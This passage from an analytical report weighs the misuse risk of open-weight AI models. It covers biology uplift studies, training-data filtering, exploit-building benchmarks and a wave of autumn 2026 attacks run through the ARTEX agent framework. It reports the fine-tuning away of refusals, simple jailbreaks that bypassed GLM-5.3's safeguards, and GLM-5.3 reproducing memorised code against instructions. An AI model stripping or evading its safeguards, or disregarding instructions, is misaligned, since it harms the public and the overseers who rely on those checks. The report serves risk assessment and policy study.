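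RAND's study is also weaker evidence about open models, because one of its two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. People using an open model altered to stop refusing would not have had that problem. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023, with their safeguards in place, gave attackers little help with planning.

### Beginners on paper and in the laboratory

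Models improved quickly after that. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions about fixing failed experiments are meant to require practical experience. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. A later press report, *Bio hazards*, puts the newest models at 55% to 61% on an expert test, level with teams of top virologists.

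A beginner may not be able to get such good answers from a model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with eight sets of written and computer tasks. Ten people with no scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with only the internet and sometimes with several leading models as well. Another 47 people, who could program but were new to biology, did the computer tasks under one condition or the other. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high as without them.

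*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' separate safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

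The table shows results from both studies. Experts took only the written tests, without AI.

| Task | Beginners with internet only | Beginners with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55% | 69% | – |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% | – |

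On the written tests, beginners with AI did better than the experts. The comparison may be unfair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The experts did better on a third test, of molecular biology.

In the laboratory, four people with AI and five without completed all three core tasks. AI users did better at growing cells, by a margin just short of statistical significance, and succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on average, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success.

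The trial was less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper limit of 2.62 is therefore more useful than the finding of "no significant difference", because it shows that a very large effect is unlikely. The researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and set the steps as separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain materials or carry out the whole process.

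The laboratory trial tested only closed models, but open models had reached a similar level of general ability by spring 2026. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how much an open model of that date could help a beginner, but a poor one for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much more capable.

### Why good answers don't guarantee a successful experiment

Experts write the questions in a virology test and include the details needed to answer them. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense, which is hard without training. In Active Site's trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

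Some of the skill is physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, the AI group came to find the models less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 2% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory. The overall chance of success is 1%. A model that made the plan perfect would raise this only to 2%, because the laboratory work would still usually fail. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, lists laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment among the remaining barriers to misuse. But doubling a small risk could matter a great deal if the attack might cause a pandemic.

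Lack of knowledge has sometimes been an obstacle to building biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use one and failed, and Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium. SecureBio's Jasper Götting suspects that much of what scientists call practical knowledge consists of scattered facts that no person can remember at once. A model can draw on them all, so the gap between written and practical ability may narrow.

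Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed were more worried about trained people than about beginners. A resentful virologist already has the laboratory skills and can tell a good AI answer from a bad one. Active Site's trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' relevant laboratory experience, so it didn't measure how much AI would help trained people.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

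Because users can remove an open model's refusals, OpenAI tried to make a copy of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing and then to do better at biology with the help of a web browser. They did not publish the altered version.

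The altered version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on average in tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give beginners significant help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below that level. Without the extra training, gpt-oss did no better on most of the tests than at least one open model that people could already download.

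This assessment was much more serious than those earlier open releases had received, and its method suits the problem. But the comparison with rivals is flawed because OpenAI did not give the other open models the same dangerous training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what those models could do as a result, so gpt-oss probably added even less than the results suggest. The tests also involved no human beginners and no laboratory work.

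It is only partly reassuring that gpt-oss is no more dangerous than o3, because OpenAI cannot monitor or ban people who run their own copies of gpt-oss. The case for release therefore depended on OpenAI's judgement that o3 fell short of the danger level, and on the open models that other companies had already published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

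### GLM-5.2 and the forecast for 2026

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it was compared with, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer could count as full cooperation.

The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2's abilities and found that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of the biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither evaluation measured whether people with GLM-5.2 got further than people without it.

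In July 2023, Dario Amodei forecast that AI might supply the missing knowledge for biological attacks within two to three years. In Active Site's trial, almost exactly two years later, nearly all the beginners using the best models of the time were unable to finish. By the end of 2025, developers were more worried. Transformer reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.2 that December as "on the cusp" of helping beginners cause severe biological harm. Six months later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI considers about equal to GPT-5.2 in general ability.

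This sequence is the strongest reason to think that open models have become more dangerous since the trial, but it relies on a developer's cautious judgement about one model and a general comparison with another. Without a new laboratory trial, no one can say whether Amodei's forecast had come true by July 2026.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models to test whether filtering dangerous biology out of the training data still protects a model once attackers can retrain it. Software searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main collection. In a milder version, a small language model also checked some of the flagged documents and restored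 those that seemed harmless. The checking added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about potentially dangerous biology, but about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing material, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The models still resisted learning much of it, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred adjustments. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not weaken the protection.

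The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard made it harder to get answers this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model. This argument is only partly convincing, because much of a model's value lies in explaining and combining what people find.

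The experiment has other limits. The models were small and fairly weak, and the attack lasted only 17 hours on two chips, so a well-funded attacker could continue for much longer. The tests used multiple-choice questions about facts, which are a poor measure of practical ability. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

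OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without these cuts. One likely explanation is that the remaining text was still enough to learn from.

Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but also one in which filtering failed on narrower scientific topics. They note that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, which makes the results hard to compare. The broader filtering that seems to work best also makes a model less useful to people who study infectious diseases. That may be acceptable for a general-purpose open model, since researchers could still use a specialised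 model under controlled access.

### How much does the absence of attacks show?

No publicly known biological attack has involved an open model. As of March 2024, Walsh knew of no reported case of anyone using AI to misuse biology, and Transformer wrote in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. Failed or abandoned attempts might never become public.

Biological attacks were very rare before language models existed. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of them, about 0.017%, used a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, and most killed nobody. Many more people have the training needed for a biological attack than ever attempt one. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. This suggests that few skilled people want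 to carry out such an attack, though it is less reassuring about people who want to but lack the skill.

The absence of known AI-enabled attacks is some evidence that open models have not doubled the rate of attacks, but it is far from conclusive. Thirty-six attacks in 50 years is 0.72 a year. If open models had doubled that rate as soon as Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, they would have caused an average of 1.8 extra attacks by February 2026, about two and a half years later. If attacks happen independently, the chance of seeing no extra ones would still be e^(−1.8), or about 17%. A smaller increase would be even harder to rule out.

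The calculation probably overstates the evidence, because Llama 2 was much less capable than the open models of 2026 and somebody's use of AI might go unnoticed. It also counts mostly minor attacks, while the case for restricting models rests on the possibility of a catastrophe. If open models had created a 1% annual chance of a catastrophic attack, the chance of seeing none in two and a half years would still be more than 97%.

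## How soon did open models match the hacking ability withheld in 2026?

Testers can measure hacking ability more directly than help with biological weapons, because they can run an attack on their own computers and see whether it works. They can therefore time how quickly open models caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days later. GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks on known flaws, but broader tests suggest it was weaker overall.

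### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

An exploit is working code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's makers did not allow, such as taking over a computer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have it first, so it kept Mythos Preview off general sale. It started Project Glasswing to give access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

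Chmura (2026) warned in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that AI could shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it, which would leave software makers less time to repair it.

OpenAI had similar reasons for holding back GPT-2, but the delay had a clearer use in 2026. A head start for defenders can prevent attacks because software makers can fix reported flaws, while false text has no equivalent fix. However, the figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws found, and users are protected from a flaw only after the maker has fixed it and they have installed the update.

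Anthropic also had less control over open access than OpenAI had in 2019, because it decided only who could use a service. People could download a model with the same ability only if another developer built one and released it openly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed competitor also from April, caught up within weeks. It became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks run by the UK's AISI, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Others doubted that Mythos was so special. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without it. Aisle, a security company with a competing product to promote, claimed that its own AI system did better in several tests.

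### GLM-5.2 was still well behind

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two later models, its most advanced, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order.

CAISI's tests found a large gap in GLM-5.2's hacking ability, although the timing of the model's release had made it look as though the government had restricted an ability that anyone could now download. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for work as an agent, at about half the running cost.

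| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 possible goals the model reaches, ranging from running the faulty code to executing code of its own choice. CTF Archive contains difficult puzzles from a training site for hackers. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

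These scores overstate the advantage a criminal would get from a closed model, because CAISI tested the American models without the external filters that the public versions have. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

In July AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models trailed at hacking. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

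- 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for people with one to three years' experience in security
- 19 for people with three to ten years
- 8 for people with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

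The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

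AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The simulated network also had no staff watching for intruders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

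Open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. This partly makes up for V4-Pro's weaker results, but repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually fails.

*Import AI 452* describes a study that tested models from 2019, the year of GPT-2, to early 2026 on hacking tasks. Ten security professionals estimated how long the tasks would take a person. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert a little over three hours. For models released since 2024, that length had doubled every 5.7 months, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same study. GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was also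 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That lag equals one doubling, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long, or roughly an hour and a half.

None of these measurements showed when an open model would match Mythos Preview. AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, but warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported that AISI still thought open models might soon have similar abilities.

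### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners could use it under controlled conditions in the meantime. Z.ai would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

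GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. On its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training and says that hacking ability developed faster than it expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately given the model hacking tasks to practise on. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in two months. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 in July was accurate, but it couldn't show how much hacking ability more training would add to a base model that people had already downloaded. Few outsiders could have matched Z.ai's training, but another well-funded company or a government might have.

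*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai had commercial reasons to look responsible as well as capable. Its shares had risen by more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

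The partners had exclusive access to the model for only two weeks, which is little time for software makers to fix flaws and for users to install the updates. Before that, Z.ai had been using its models for defence. It said they had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

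The delay did little to improve the safeguards. Z.ai had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with downloaded copies. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Z.ai released its model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it used only two stages and, before finishing the work, announced roughly how long the delay would last. This suggests that it did not expect to find a reason to cancel the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking.

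### Why the tests rank the models differently

Z.ai published results from three hacking tests. GLM-5.3 beat the best American models on one and was far behind them on the other two.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
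| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws. The model gets a description of the flaw and has to show that it can trigger the flaw, usually by making the program crash. ExploitBench and ExploitGym also start from a known flaw, but the model has to turn it into an attack.

A crash shows that a program has a bug, but it may not help an attacker, who needs to control what the program does next. That takes several more steps, and modern software has protections against them. Small differences in reliability compound over these steps. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and one that succeeds 85% of the time will look similar on a one-step test, but on a ten-step exploit the first will succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and the second about 20%.

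CyberGym has also become too easy to separate the leading models. All six in the table scored between 77% and 85%, so GLM-5.3's lead of less than one percentage point over Fable 5 means little. The 24-point gap on ExploitBench is much more informative.

Triggering known flaws is also easier than discovering new ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites CyberGym's developers, whose AI agents produced 759 crashes, from which people confirmed only nine new flaws. A high CyberGym score therefore doesn't show that a model can search a large program and reliably report real, unknown flaws.

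Z.ai's results are mildly reassuring, because a model that is relatively better at the first stage, finding flaws, should be relatively more useful to defenders. A defender can often repair a flaw after learning where it is and how to trigger it, while an attacker usually needs a finished exploit. But GLM-5.3 improved most at the later stages, where it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2.

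### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Independent testers confirmed most of Z.ai's ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3, which equals 8.70 points out of 16. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the best open model at hacking and gave it about 9.8 points, or 61%. Japan's AI Safety Institute gave it 8.34, or 52%, on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one, which probably explains much of the gap between their scores.

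In July CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57%, slightly below its later score for GLM-5.3. The scores suggest that the two models are close on this test, but they don't show that GLM-5.3 is better. Its score is the best of three attempts, which is naturally higher than a typical one, and CAISI may have counted Mythos Preview's attempts differently.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion on 29 September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, assuming both had 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least six successes more than half the time, so this result can't show which model is better.

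In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, control over what the program does next, on eight of the 41 tasks. Opus 4.8 did so on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The testers ran the submitted code to confirm that the attacks worked. Running the test with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 a task.

However, these attacks were on V8 alone. Chrome runs V8 inside further layers of protection, so getting through V8 does not give an attacker control of the computer. The flaws were also all publicly known, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses or exploits of them. The test therefore can't show how well GLM-5.3 would do against a complete, up-to-date browser, though Epoch AI has since used the model to produce working exploits for Firefox.

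The Japanese institute nearly missed the ability. In its first test, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points, less than GLM-5.2, because it submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The score rose almost fourteenfold after the testers corrected the set-up. At the start of October, before it tested GLM-5.3, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open models only to a limited extent. A low score can mean that a model is weak or that the test set-up kept it from showing its ability, and attackers have plenty of time to try other set-ups.

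GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open model and that GLM-5.3 refused nothing. In the attacks it completed, it moved between machines on a network and repaired its own tools when they failed. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models. According to Irregular, closed models began to show similar progress with GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

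Irregular also found that memorised code may inflate some other scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had recalled the original code, which could help it see what had changed. The model often reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models also recall code from memory, so this does not explain why one model scores higher than another, but it can make all of them look better than they are at finding flaws in unfamiliar software.

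Epoch AI's estimate is the least favourable to GLM-5.3. On 16 October, Epoch reported that the model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on the Cyber ECI, a version of its capability index for hacking. Counting back from the release of the weights gives a date between late January and late February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By this measure, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models of that period but not with Mythos Preview.

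Several of these testers have an interest in the results. Z.ai benefits if customers think its model rivals the best American ones. Anthropic sells a competing product, and its warning about GLM-5.3's weak safeguards also advertises Anthropic's own safeguards. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. The ExploitBench results are still believable, because Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute have different interests and got similar scores. Anthropic also had little to gain from finding that a free model almost equalled one it had restricted.

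GLM-5.3 had therefore matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits, but probably not in overall hacking ability. Running GLM-5.3 on AISI's 32-step network, where AISI has already tested the leading closed models, would be a better test of overall ability.

### 143 days compared with earlier estimates

GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days (4.7 months) after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had predicted only that the ability would spread "eventually". Adding earlier measurements of the lag to 7 April gives more precise expected dates.

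| Measurement | Lag | Implied date for an open match |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from 2025 | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| *Import AI 452*, GLM-5 | 5.7 months | Late September 2026 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general ability in early 2026 | 4 months | August 2026 |

Open models caught up at building exploits about a month sooner than GLM-5's lag implied, and well before AISI's 2025 figures suggested they would. They also took less than the roughly six months the Brown University students needed to publish a copy of GPT-2, although Mythos Preview was far more expensive to match. If Epoch AI is right about hacking ability in general, open models took longer than 143 days to catch up fully.

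Anthropic's own lead over open models was longer too, at more than six months if it finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume. The public got a comparable closed model before GLM-5.3, when GPT-5.5 came out in April.

The best closed models had improved by the time GLM-5.3 was released. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and solved about twice as many ExploitGym tasks. Defenders with access to the newest closed models therefore still had better tools than attackers who relied on GLM-5.3, even though the ability Anthropic had restricted in April was now freely available.

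Newer open models may have narrowed that gap, but their scores on general tests are a poor guide to how well they hack. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work with a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3% and GLM-5.3 scored 88.2%. Kimi K3 scored only 32% on ExploitBench, and CAISI got the same result. Extra training on top of the base model more than doubled GLM's ExploitBench score in one release. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 in the same way, so K3.1 Pro could be much better at hacking and needs its own test.

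## Did cyberattacks grow once that ability could be downloaded?

AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, and some attackers used open models. But the rise also followed the release of a free program that lets almost any model carry out an attack. The attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as exposed keys, and there is little sign that they needed the advanced exploits that had worried Anthropic.

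### What people predicted in April

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it warned that the ability would soon spread and that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be "severe". Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers who had Mythos would get many zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's makers have had no chance to fix. He said these would cover "essentially all the software on Earth" and wrote, "It would be chaos." On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Lambert (2026) collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to compare them with events.

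Anthropic warned only that the fallout "could" be severe, which is almost impossible to refute. Mowshowitz's warning is easier to check, because if he were right, attackers would break into many kinds of software at once through previously unknown flaws. Wiblin's "disaster" would have to do much more damage than earlier hacks. To blame open models, investigators would also have to show that the attackers used them.

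All three warnings were about Mythos itself, before software makers had fixed the flaws it could find. GLM-5.3 became available almost five months later and was probably weaker overall, so the months after its release are only an indirect test of those warnings.

In June, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers who use a closed model risk leaving a record of their methods and targets with its developer, and that GLM-5.2, an open model, removed that risk. Saxe expected a black market in private access to such models, and thought attackers would probably begin managing teams of AI agents before the end of the year.

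Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint saw less immediate danger. He told Axios that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had found was poor, and that few hackers had the skill to use AI on a large scale. He did say that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals.

### A free program for attacking networks

ARTEX, which a Chinese developer posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in July, supplied much of that missing skill. It is a framework, a program that directs an AI model through a long task. Its stated purpose is penetration testing, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) describes how it works. The user names a target and a goal, and one AI agent chooses a step. Other agents carry it out with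 ordinary hacking tools and add what they find to a shared map of the target, which the first agent uses to choose the next step.

In late September and early October, an attacker used ARTEX against South Korean banks. At least nine banks were targeted, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 customers and exposed details such as their incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026).

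By the time the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, other users had made more than 12,000 copies of the code. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and 24 November, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to legitimate testers, but the developer could not recall the program, just as Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3.

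Government-backed groups adopted it too. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have misused the program, including China's Salt Typhoon. Another, Storm-0940, which Microsoft links to the Chinese state, broke into the systems of ConnectWise, which makes software that businesses use to manage their computers. Its AI agents then tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the targeting failed, but that in several cases the group gained high-level access in less than three hours.

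Another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations in October and planted malicious software at nine of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. In November, American newspapers reported that hackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other intelligence agencies (Greig, *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, 2026).

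### What officials reported

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers could combine frameworks such as ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers let people use a company's model without dealing with the company. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used each route.

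The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited or the tools their agents ran, but the agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than people. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. The NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

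American agencies were even less precise. A few days before the FBI's warning of 5 December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks. It gave no total and did not separate failed attempts from break-ins. The FBI said that campaigns had targeted governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, but it named no victims. It called the attacks "SI-enabled", with "SI" short for "super intelligence". Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a presidential order requires this term in place of "AI", so the term is not evidence of how capable the attackers' models were.

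On 8 December Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI cyber official, went further, saying that some AI-driven intrusions had gone from break-in to stolen data in under three hours and that humans could no longer defend against such attacks (Okeke, 2026, *FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours*). Both this and the NCSC's advice can be true, because staff may be too slow to stop an attack in progress even if they had months to remove the exposed key that made it possible.

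The clearest figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* in November 2026. In the spring, the regulator had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the cases probably involved AI, but the figures do not separate them from the rest. One break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so reports may have grown faster than attacks.

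### Which models did the attackers use?

The evidence about models is much thinner than the evidence that attacks increased.

| Event or report | Effect | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, September and October | At least nine banks targeted, with about 25,000 customers affected at one | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, with the open GLM-5.3 and the closed Grok 4.6 |
| Vapor Panda, October | More than 200 organisations targeted, malicious software at nine | DeepSeek and another commercial model |
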